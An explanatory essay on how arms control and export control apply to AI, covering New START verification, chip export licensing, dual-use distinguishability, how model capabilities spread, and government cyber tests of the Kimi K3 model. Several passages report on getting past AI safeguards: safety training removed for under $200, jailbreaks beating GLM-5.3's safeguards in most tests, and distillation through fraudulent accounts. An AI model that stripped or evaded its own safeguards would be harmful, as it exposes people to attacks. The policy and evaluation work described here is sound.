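# How regulating AI differs from controlling arms and trade, and what still transfers

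## What do arms control and export control regulate, and how?

Arms control and export control are legal tools that states use to limit dangerous technology. Arms control consists of agreements between states that limit the possession, testing, deployment or use of weapons. Export control is national law under which a government lists goods, software and technical knowledge and requires a licence to send them to certain destinations, users or uses. Many listed items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military or harmful applications. Artificial intelligence (AI) is also dual-use, and governments and researchers now propose both tools for it.

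### Possession, transfer and use

A rule can apply when someone possesses an item, transfers it or uses it, and arms control treaties include rules of all three kinds. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, counts any agreement on a weapon as arms control, whether it covers research, use in war or any stage in between. The agreements it cites apply at different stages. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions forbid states to make or stockpile the weapon but do not restrict the underlying technology. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, capped the number of long-range nuclear weapons each country could keep. An international protocol forbids armies to use lasers designed to blind people permanently, but does not limit how powerful a laser may be. The Chemical Weapons Convention is unusually broad, forbidding its members to develop,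 produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

Export control mainly regulates transfer. An American company needs no export licence to design powerful chips or store them in Texas. The requirement starts when the chips are about to leave the country. Export control also regulates use indirectly, because the licensing authority asks what the buyer will do with the item.

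### A treaty limit, from definition to breach

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010 to limit their long-range nuclear arms. The treaty allowed each side 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, and 1,550 deployed warheads. The warhead limit is the most instructive because a warhead is small and sits out of sight under a missile's nose cone.

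The treaty defines how to count warheads. For missiles, it counts reentry vehicles, which carry warheads back down through the atmosphere. Each deployed bomber counts as one warhead, whatever its load. A conventional warhead on a covered missile counts too, so inspectors never have to tell a nuclear one from a conventional one. The treaty also ties the start of counting for new hardware to a physical event with a date. A missile counts once it first leaves the factory, and a silo counts once workers first install and close its door.

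Then each side declares what it has. Under New START, Washington and Moscow had to exchange their warhead totals twice a year, broken down by missile type and by base. A shared database listed every covered missile and bomber by serial number and location. *The New START Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) describes the notices that kept this database current, including one at least 48 hours before a solid-fuel missile left its factory. Each side could check the other's declarations with its own satellites and other remote sensors, which the treaty calls "national technical means". Neither side could interfere with the other's sensors or hide weapons from them, although ordinary shelters at missile bases were allowed.

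Satellites cannot count the warheads on a missile, so the treaty also allowed up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. When inspectors arrived at one of these bases, the host told them how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the reentry vehicles to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. This is called managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The inspectors could check only about ten missiles a year in a force of up to 700 missiles and bombers, but the host did not know which ones they would choose, and the risk of exposure was meant to discourage false declarations.

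The procedure is weakest in dealing with a breach. New START had a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was supposed to meet at least twice a year and could decide only by consensus, but it had no court and no fines. Either party could answer a violation in kind or withdraw on three months' notice. Russia refused to restart inspections after a pause for COVID-19, and in February 2023 it announced that it was suspending the treaty. The United States stopped sending its data in March and its notifications in June, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

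Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, put its force at 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association. With so thin a margin, the loss of inspections mattered. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024, but could not exclude a small excess during parts of the year. It added that inspections and data would have narrowed this uncertainty without removing it. American intelligence could therefore still rule out large-scale cheating, but it needed the treaty's inspections and data to check for an excess of a few warheads.

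New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the two countries still had no replacement when the six months ended.

### An export licence, from control list to penalty

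Suppose an American exporter wants to send a batch of Nvidia H200 AI chips to an internet company in China. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern the shipment, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers them. According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, the exporter's obligations depend on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

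The exporter first classifies the item using the Commerce Control List, which describes goods by technical parameters, and is responsible for any mistake. The H200 belongs under entry 3A090.a, for advanced computing chips. If no entry fit, the chip would fall under EAR99, a residual class for everything that is subject to the rules but not on the list. Software and technology that are already public mostly fall outside the rules.

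The exporter then checks the destination. For most entries, this means consulting the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons for control, where an X means that the shipment needs a licence. Some entries specify their own destinations instead. Chips classified under 3A090.a need a licence to be exported to China.

The exporter must also check the customer and the purpose. BIS lists people and firms with whom trade is forbidden or needs a licence, and it also restricts certain end uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction. These checks apply even to goods on no control list. Requiring a licence for such goods because of their intended use or user is called a catch-all control. According to Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, these controls usually apply internationally when the buyer wants the item for weapons of mass destruction or the means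 of delivering them, or for military purposes in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

If no exception applies, the exporter files an application, and the outcome depends heavily on the policy under which officials review it. Until January 2026, they reviewed applications to export chips of this class to China under a presumption of denial, so an application would almost certainly fail. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for chips below two ceilings. The law firm Fenwick lists these as 21,000 for total processing performance, a score based on the chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles, and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth. The H200 is below both. Among other conditions, BIS requires that the Chinese buyer screen its own customers and that an independent laboratory in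 the United States has tested the product.

In November 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives released data on some of the licensing decisions that followed, which Inquisitr summarised in *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips and got licences for about a quarter of them, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which are both on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. It is unclear how many of the chips arrived. A licence permits a shipment but does not require it, and Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in one quarter, as Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

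Exporting without a required licence can bring penalties that no treaty partner can impose. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a wilful violation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also issue a denial order, which bars the offender from dealing in American exports and makes it illegal for others to help them do so.

When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, American law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* lists universities and high-technology research institutions among the typical applicants for deemed export licences. Goods made abroad can also fall under American rules if they contain enough controlled American content or are the direct product of certain American technology.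 Many other states run similar systems. They agree on common control lists by consensus through the Wassenaar Arrangement, then apply those lists under their own laws.

### What both systems assume

For all their differences, a warhead inspection and a chip licence depend on the same four assumptions.

To control an item, officials must be able to define it and count it. New START could cap warheads because both governments agreed to count each reentry vehicle as one warhead. The chip rule uses a processing score and a bandwidth figure to define which chips it covers, and a licence specifies how many may be exported.

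They must also be able to tell the military or prohibited version of a technology from the permitted one. How easily an outsider can do this is called distinguishability. The New START negotiators created visible differences where none existed. American B-1 bombers that no longer carried nuclear weapons had to have a visible distinguishing feature, recorded in the database, and a missile truck used for other permitted work at a declared site had to have a different colour or pattern of paint. Export officials have a harder job with software. Under the Wassenaar rules, software that a list does not name may still be subject to control if someone "specially designed or modified" it for a controlled item, and SIPRI notes that some states read those words more strictly than others.

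Arms control and export control both depend on someone being able to see the controlled item move. Satellites can observe a missile leaving a factory by road or rail, and notice is given before it leaves. A crate of chips sent abroad needs an export declaration and passes through customs.

Finally, a state must have command over whoever holds the item. Armed forces hold strategic missiles and take orders, and exporters are subject to courts. Even a state's command over its armed forces can fail. Germany and Britain refrained from bombing each other's cities at the start of the Second World War, until German aircraft strayed off target in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, which ended the restraint. Lamberth and Scharre use the case to show how fragile a rule is when a party can break it by accident.

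### AI as an object of regulation

"Regulating AI" can mean regulating chips, model weights, access to a running model, or outputs. These are worth distinguishing because different people hold them and they are transferred in different ways.

Chips provide compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Firms such as Nvidia and AMD design the chips, data centre owners buy them by the thousand, and they travel as freight. Data centre owners can also rent out compute over the internet, so customers in another country can use it without the chips crossing a border. Lawmakers also use training compute to decide when a rule applies. They measure it in operations, the single arithmetic steps of a training run, and a compute threshold is the amount above which a rule applies.

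Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Their weights are the most closely guarded, and are generally stored on the servers of the company that trained the model or of a cloud provider. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so its holders can be anywhere. Transferring weights means copying a file, over a network or on a drive, so the sender keeps the original.

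American law counts such a copy as an export, since the definition in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* includes any transmission out of the country "in any manner". The classification of the weights is less settled. According to SIPRI, AI models may be controlled as software or as technology. The category can decide, for example, whether a company needs a licence before a foreign engineer in its own office may handle the weights, because the American deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program.

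Most people who use AI never handle the model's weights. They use a website, an app or their own program to send requests to a model running on a server that may be on another continent. The developer or its cloud provider holds the model and decides who gets an account, and the company can withdraw a user's access. The United States restricted this kind of access in June 2026, when it applied export controls to running models for the first time, in an order against the developer Anthropic.

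Outputs are what the model returns, such as text, computer code or a design. The user has a copy and can forward or publish it. Some outputs could be subject to control for what they contain, since the Wassenaar definition of technology, "specific information necessary for the development, production or use" of a product, does not depend on who or what wrote the information. A developer can also acquire some of a model's abilities without holding its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

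## Does dual use make AI harder to control than weapons?

A rocket can carry a satellite or a warhead, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Almost every weapon technology is dual use, and states have still negotiated limits on many of them. Dual use by itself therefore cannot explain why AI should be harder to control than missiles or reactors. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe proposed that two more specific properties matter: distinguishability, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and military organisations.

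### Two properties of a dual-use technology

An agreement needs more monitoring when a technology has low distinguishability, meaning that outsiders struggle to tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical features, how far the military and civilian versions share a production process, how they look once deployed, and how fast an owner could convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to recognise because it has large guns and heavy armour that merchant ships lack. Biological agents are microscopic, and researchers may grow the same ones to develop medicines or to make weapons. If outsiders cannot see the difference, a government can break the agreement without hiding its work, so its rivals will want inspectors inside its laboratories.

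When a technology is highly integrated into a country's economy and military, inspectors learn more that the country wants to keep secret. Suppose two states ban armed drones and let each other inspect civilian drone factories. The inspectors could also learn how many military drones those factories could build in a war, which buildings to bomb first, and how the manufacturers design their power systems. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn far less about the host's tanks, ships and aircraft, because nuclear technology has few uses and its owners keep it separate from other technology.

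Every arms agreement involves a trade-off between transparency and security. Vaynman and Volpe expect this trade-off to defeat almost any agreement in the "dead zone", where a technology is widely used and its military versions are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. They expect the fewest obstacles where military versions are obvious and uses are few. In the two mixed cases, they expect agreements with suitable checks. If the technology is hard to distinguish but has few uses, the checks would be close inspections of a narrow set of activities. If it is easy to distinguish but widely used, they would be satellites or restricted inspections.

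### What the history of weapons shows

To test these predictions, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology states have used to arm themselves in the modern era. They started from existing lists of important military and civilian technologies, kept only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. This gave them 24 technologies, which became 29 episodes after they split the history of any technology whose character had changed. They graded each episode high or low on both properties, scoring military and civilian integration separately, and then searched the negotiating record for signs that worries about cheating or spying had shaped the outcome.

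| Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes with an agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 of 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970 |
| High | High | 16 of 16 | Warships |
| Low | Low | 3 of 6 | Nuclear technology |
| Low | High | 1 of 5 | Satellites and spacecraft after 1970 |

The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Vaynman and Volpe count 23 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate and five as neutral.

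Their best evidence comes from technologies that changed position. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites had already found the main Soviet space launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its missiles. The United States asked to inspect both programmes, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s both countries kept long-range missiles in hardened silos at remote sites, while their space rockets had grown larger and still stood on well-known launch pads. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Fear of nuclear war and a more even balance of forces also made a deal attractive, but they do not explain why the Americans dropped that demand.

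Space technology moved in the opposite direction. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without provisions for verification. During the 1970s, spacecraft became able to dock with satellites, an ability that could be used for repair or sabotage. Armed forces and shipping companies also came to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose too much. Hostility between the superpowers cannot fully explain the failure of the talks, since they signed a missile treaty, SALT II, in June 1979 while the anti-satellite talks were stalled.

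The totals in the table are weaker evidence than these two histories. Three of the sixteen agreements on widely used, distinguishable weapons were terms that victors imposed on defeated countries. The dead zone contains only five episodes, and the summary of results mentions no attempt at an agreement on motor vehicles. Some of the grading also depends on the outcome it is supposed to explain. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology have the same grades: hard to distinguish, widely used in industry, and little used by armed forces. But Vaynman and Volpe's online appendix puts only biotechnology in the dead zone, because the biotechnology industry resisted inspections more strongly than the chemical industry did.

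### Where AI falls

AI is not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe gave a good reason for excluding components, means of production and technologies that merely improve other weapons. Semiconductors and high-performance computers would count as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and no treaty limits them. Including them would have made the theory look stronger, even though states had little to gain from limiting them.

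The same caution applies to the authors' forecast that attempts to control AI will face insurmountable challenges, because it extends a pattern found in weapons to a kind of technology they had left out. They repeated the forecast in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) used their theory to reach a similar conclusion about arms control for AI "in general". But if governments come to fear advanced AI as they feared nuclear war, they may accept more intrusion than they considered for semiconductors.

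The forecast also treats AI as a single technology. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at OpenAI, instead applies the theory to each stage of a model's development and finds that distinguishability varies considerably between stages. The table below compares three AI items with two older technologies.

| Item | Distinguishability | Integration | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo-based missile | High | Low | Few obstacles to a limit |
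| Fermenter | Low | High in industry, low in armed forces | Almost no verifiable limit |
| Training cluster | Fair for size, low for purpose | High | A limit on size is possible, a limit on purpose is not |
| Model weights | Very low | High | Dead zone |
| Model fine-tuned for targeting | Low until someone sees its data or the weapon it runs in | Few uses, but close ties to secret systems | A limit on the weapon is more likely than one on the model |

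A silo strongly suggests a weapon, because a missile has to be ready at short notice in any weather, while crews spend days preparing a space rocket on an open pad. Some former Russian missile silos were later used for civilian space launches, but Vaynman and Volpe note that these sites gained new supporting infrastructure above ground. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that a fermenter, by contrast, may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the plant around it may hold valuable trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

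A training cluster is the set of thousands of linked chips on which a developer trains a model. Daley notes that it is a large industrial installation that needs power, cooling and networking, so outsiders have something to look for. But the same cluster may serve academic research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who tried to tell these uses apart could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and how a leading company organises its most valuable process.

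How easily inspectors can distinguish the cluster therefore depends on what a rule restricts. Very large undeclared training runs leave physical traces because of their size, but a run's military purpose leaves almost none. Missile treaties had a version of this problem. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. Nobody would have mistaken either for a civilian rocket, but an inspector looking only at the first stage could not have told which missile it belonged to.

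Model weights are the hardest of the five items to control. Nothing about their form marks them as military, and the same weights can serve civilian and military uses. Hickey points out that a model built for customer support can also analyse intelligence, and one built for medical diagnosis can help sort casualties on a battlefield. Inspection would also be unusually risky, because an inspector with a full copy of the weights has the model itself, whereas visiting a missile base does not give an inspector a missile.

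Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, can make the model's purpose clearer. In Hickey's example, a model that recognises ordinary objects learns from satellite and sensor data to spot an adversary's missile movements. Anyone who saw that data would understand what the model was for. But the data would also show what the country's satellites and sensors can detect, which its armed forces would want to hide. And because fine-tuning costs far less than the original training, a government could keep a civilian model and convert it only when needed.

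Hickey rates hardware as the part of an AI system whose military and civilian uses are easiest to tell apart, so a model's purpose is easier to see when it is part of a weapon. States have already agreed limits on cruise missiles and combat aircraft, and such limits can apply whatever software the weapon runs. But AI may also make weapons harder to tell from civilian equipment. Vaynman and Volpe warn in their 2025 chapter that a warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so a navy could fit missile launchers to an automated cargo ship that still looked like a merchant vessel.

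They propose making military AI look different on purpose. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and agree, for example, to put technical markers in military models or run them on separate hardware and isolated networks. The proposal cites the missile silo as a precedent, since governments built silos to protect missiles from attack and made them easier to identify as a side effect. Isolated networks are more likely to work than markers, because armed forces have their own security reasons to keep using them, just as governments had their own reasons to build silos. A marker is useful mainly to the other side, so a government that wanted to hide a military model could leave it out. For now, commercial and military AI are moving closer together. Help Net Security lists partnerships to put advanced models into military tools between Anduril and OpenAI, Palantir and Microsoft,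 and Lockheed Martin and Meta.

### Is AI a weapon at all?

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison with weapons, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology and "not a weapon at all". Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the bomb is by far the most important political use of nuclear technology. AI has uses in every sector, and they expect the most common to be commercial tools and military aids such as decision support. They add that AI has no scarce ingredient comparable to enriched uranium, although advanced chips come closest. In their view, even an old and crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's strategic position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They would rather rely on standards bodies and on regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration.

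AI is a general-purpose technology, and Vaynman and Volpe's 2025 chapter compares it to electricity and the combustion engine. But states can still agree to forbid particular uses of such a technology. Lasers carry data and guide instruments, for example, yet states banned laser weapons designed to blind people. States can also limit something whose value increases gradually. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the tonnage of warships, even though a slightly larger battleship is only slightly more powerful.

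Horowitz and Kahn's argument is therefore strong against a treaty on "AI" but weaker against a rule on one dangerous capability. Governments and researchers have already tried to write such rules. As Hickey describes, a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data at a lower compute threshold than other models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an agreement might hold back models that can automate AI research by limiting computer code to 5% of the training data and requiring the finished model to score below a set level on tests of research ability. A serious drawback is that a model trained on so little code would probably also be worse at ordinary programming.

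Finding and exploiting software flaws is a harder case. The capability is specific enough to define, and an examiner can test whether a model finds a flaw in a program and writes code to exploit it. Vaynman and Volpe draw a similar line in their dataset, which counts tools for breaking into or disrupting computers as "cyber weapons" but does not count information technology as a weapon. They still place these tools in the dead zone, because defenders use them too. Attackers and defenders both use the free program Nmap to scan networks for weak points. Companies also hire penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with permission and need the latest methods that criminals use. A model does the same work to find a flaw whether the user wants to repair the program or break into it.

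Because of this overlap, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared AI with cryptography, which also runs on ordinary computers and can protect as well as harm. Governments had struggled to regulate cryptography through export controls. Regulators have more opportunities to prevent biological misuse than hacking, which requires little more than a computer and a connection. Someone who gets dangerous biological instructions from a model must still obtain materials and carry out physical steps, and Hickey recommends continuing to monitor those physical barriers.

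Whether hacking is permitted depends on who the user is and whether the target's owner has agreed. An inspector can't learn either fact by examining the model. A rule could instead govern access. For example, Hickey suggests that developers give vetted researchers versions of models with greater dual-use potential. This approach depends on the developer keeping the weights private and checking its customers.

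Alternatively, states could regulate behaviour, which Vaynman and Volpe consider more promising for technologies in the dead zone. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this by prohibiting the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession. But states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done, and after a cyberattack they may not know who was responsible.

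## Why does AI capability spread faster than weapons do?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, eight decades after the first test in 1945. The basic physics has been public for most of that time, but a state that wants a bomb must enrich uranium or produce plutonium in plants that take years to build, and each additional bomb needs more material. A frontier AI model is also expensive to develop, but its weights are a file that can be copied at almost no cost.

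Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, shows how quickly such a file can travel. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). At one byte per parameter, the file is about 2.8 terabytes, or 22.4 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit line, common in data centres, carries that in about 37 minutes, while a 100-megabit home connection would need 62 hours. Everyone who receives the file can pass it on. If each holder sent it to one new person every 37 minutes, a single copy would become 1,024 in a little over six hours.

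### Four routes to the same capability

Outsiders can acquire a developer's capability by using published weights, stealing unpublished ones, distilling the model through ordinary access, or developing a comparable model themselves.

AI capability spreads fastest when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can download them. Only the developer, or a government with power over the developer, can slow this. Some Chinese developers have started to delay or alter their releases. In August 2026, Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026), although the weights were public by the following month. Moonshot deliberately reduced the ability of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) before releasing its weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*,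 2026). Removing an ability should protect better than training a model to refuse requests, because safety training can be undone. Researchers did this to one large open-weight model for less than $200 (Toh and Jain, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). But users can also try to train a missing ability back in.

Stealing a model's weights leaves the owner's copy in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. Developers can slow thieves by limiting access to the weights and the speed at which data can leave the servers. If a company capped outgoing traffic at 100 megabits per second, copying a model of K3's size would take 62 hours instead of 37 minutes, giving security staff more time to spot the transfer. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, expects theft to be an option mainly for state agencies, organised criminals and well-funded competitors.

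A company can distill a rival's model by collecting its answers through ordinary accounts, without breaking in. In June 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of doing this through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). That is about 1,160 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to pass as a busy customer's.

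Providers can slow distillation by checking who their customers are and closing suspicious accounts. OpenAI suspended customers affiliated with Alibaba in the same month. Rules based on a customer's country are easier to avoid. OpenAI and Google had reportedly supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and American export law allowed this. The Atlantic Council recommends that resellers and business customers disclose their real owners.

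How much Chinese developers owe to distillation is disputed. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own architecture, and that it still improved K3.1 Pro after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. Neither point is strong evidence that Moonshot did not benefit from distillation. A company can distil a rival's model while also improving its own architecture, and K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so it would have kept anything K3 gained from distillation.

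Independent rediscovery is the hardest route to close because it requires nothing from the original developer. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen. The two rivals reached this level in the same month, so neither is likely to have copied the other.

The need for money and hardware slows this route. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier models, and that the cost of keeping up with the best models rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Matching an older model gets cheaper, however, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1 in January 2025 despite severe American restrictions on chips. Gomes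 (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, takes this as evidence that such restrictions cannot by themselves prevent highly capable models from emerging.

### How far open-weight models trail

Comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private, gives a measure of how long a capability takes to become downloadable. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on an index of general capability and looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached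 these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

Open-weight models appear to lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in general capabilities. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that in October 2026 the top open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. On its general index, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months between January and May.

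AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) used the institute's own hacking tests and put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's latest results suggest that the gap has broadly held since then. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the open-weight model did about as well as the closed one, which dates from June 2026, on three new simulated networks.

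These figures depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests, so public scores may understate the lag.

### The test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well the model could hack. They reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

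One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and measures how close it gets to a working exploit for each. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes.

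| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited to the point of arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3 was well behind the closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In the network attack, GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 on average.

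The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones. It had no active defenders and had a path deliberately built into it, and the testers gave the model its initial access. The testers also switched off the safeguards on the closed models to measure their full ability, so the public versions would have refused more often. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

One success in ten still matters, because an attacker can try again. If the true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. Against a defended network, though, repeated failures would probably raise an alarm. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released the weights. Attackers can therefore now make those attempts on their own hardware, where Moonshot cannot see them.

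### Controls buy time

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its use, block customers, update its safeguards or withdraw it. Toh and Jain point out that the developer loses all these options for every downloaded copy. A government that regrets a chip licence can refuse the next shipment, but nobody can recall published weights. Rules on weights and access can therefore delay the spread of a capability but probably cannot prevent it for good. Their value depends on how long the delay lasts and how people use that time.

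Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the clearest example so far. In April 2026 the company gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, written at Anthropic) concluded that similarly capable models had arrived. GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

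Five months is useful only if defenders also repair the flaws they find and the repairs reach users. In an October 2026 experiment described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 was given Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so a slow update can leave users more exposed than before.

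### Hardware and slow adoption

Someone who has downloaded a large model still needs the hardware to run it. At one byte per parameter, K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. Serving many users at once takes far more hardware. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 30 countries had public cloud centres with suitable chips. Customers elsewhere can rent these chips, but the cloud company can see who is renting and cut them off.

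Organisations also need time to put a model to use. A hospital or an army has to connect it to existing systems, test it and train staff. Even if a rival state has the weights, it may need years to build them into its armed forces.

Scarce hardware and slow adoption matter less for a small group that wants to carry out one attack, because it needs only one working copy of a model and can rent chips for a few hours. AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6. The group may not need the largest model either, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models' performance within a year or less. Slow adoption may even help attackers, because many targets are large organisations that are slow to adopt new defences.

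### Whom does withholding a model delay?

Withholding an AI model delays only those who cannot get a comparable one elsewhere. Commey built a mathematical model around this observation in July 2026. In it, a laboratory with a dual-use AI model can keep it under controlled access, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with almost none.

If the laboratory withholds the model, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each wait a random time for a substitute. Each group's rate of getting one, λ, is the sum of the rates for all its routes, including theft, distillation and foreign releases. The chance that a group has a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt).

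Commey assumes that the attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and the defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, the attackers have a 61% chance of holding a substitute and the defenders a 50% chance. Immediate publication would have raised both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders. Whenever the attackers find substitutes faster than the defenders, withholding reduces the defenders' access more.

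The laboratory may still have reason not to publish. Publication gives almost the full capability to opportunistic attackers, who lack the skill or money to find a substitute, and the laboratory cannot undo it. Each of the four policies is best under some assumptions, and the rates are themselves assumed, not measured.

Giving selected defenders early access works only if they deploy their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the laboratory publishes. Suppose the head start is five months and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year. Under the model's assumptions, defenders who need three months on average to deploy would finish in time in about 71% of cases, and those who need a year in about 29%. Helping defenders deploy faster can therefore matter as much as extending the head start.

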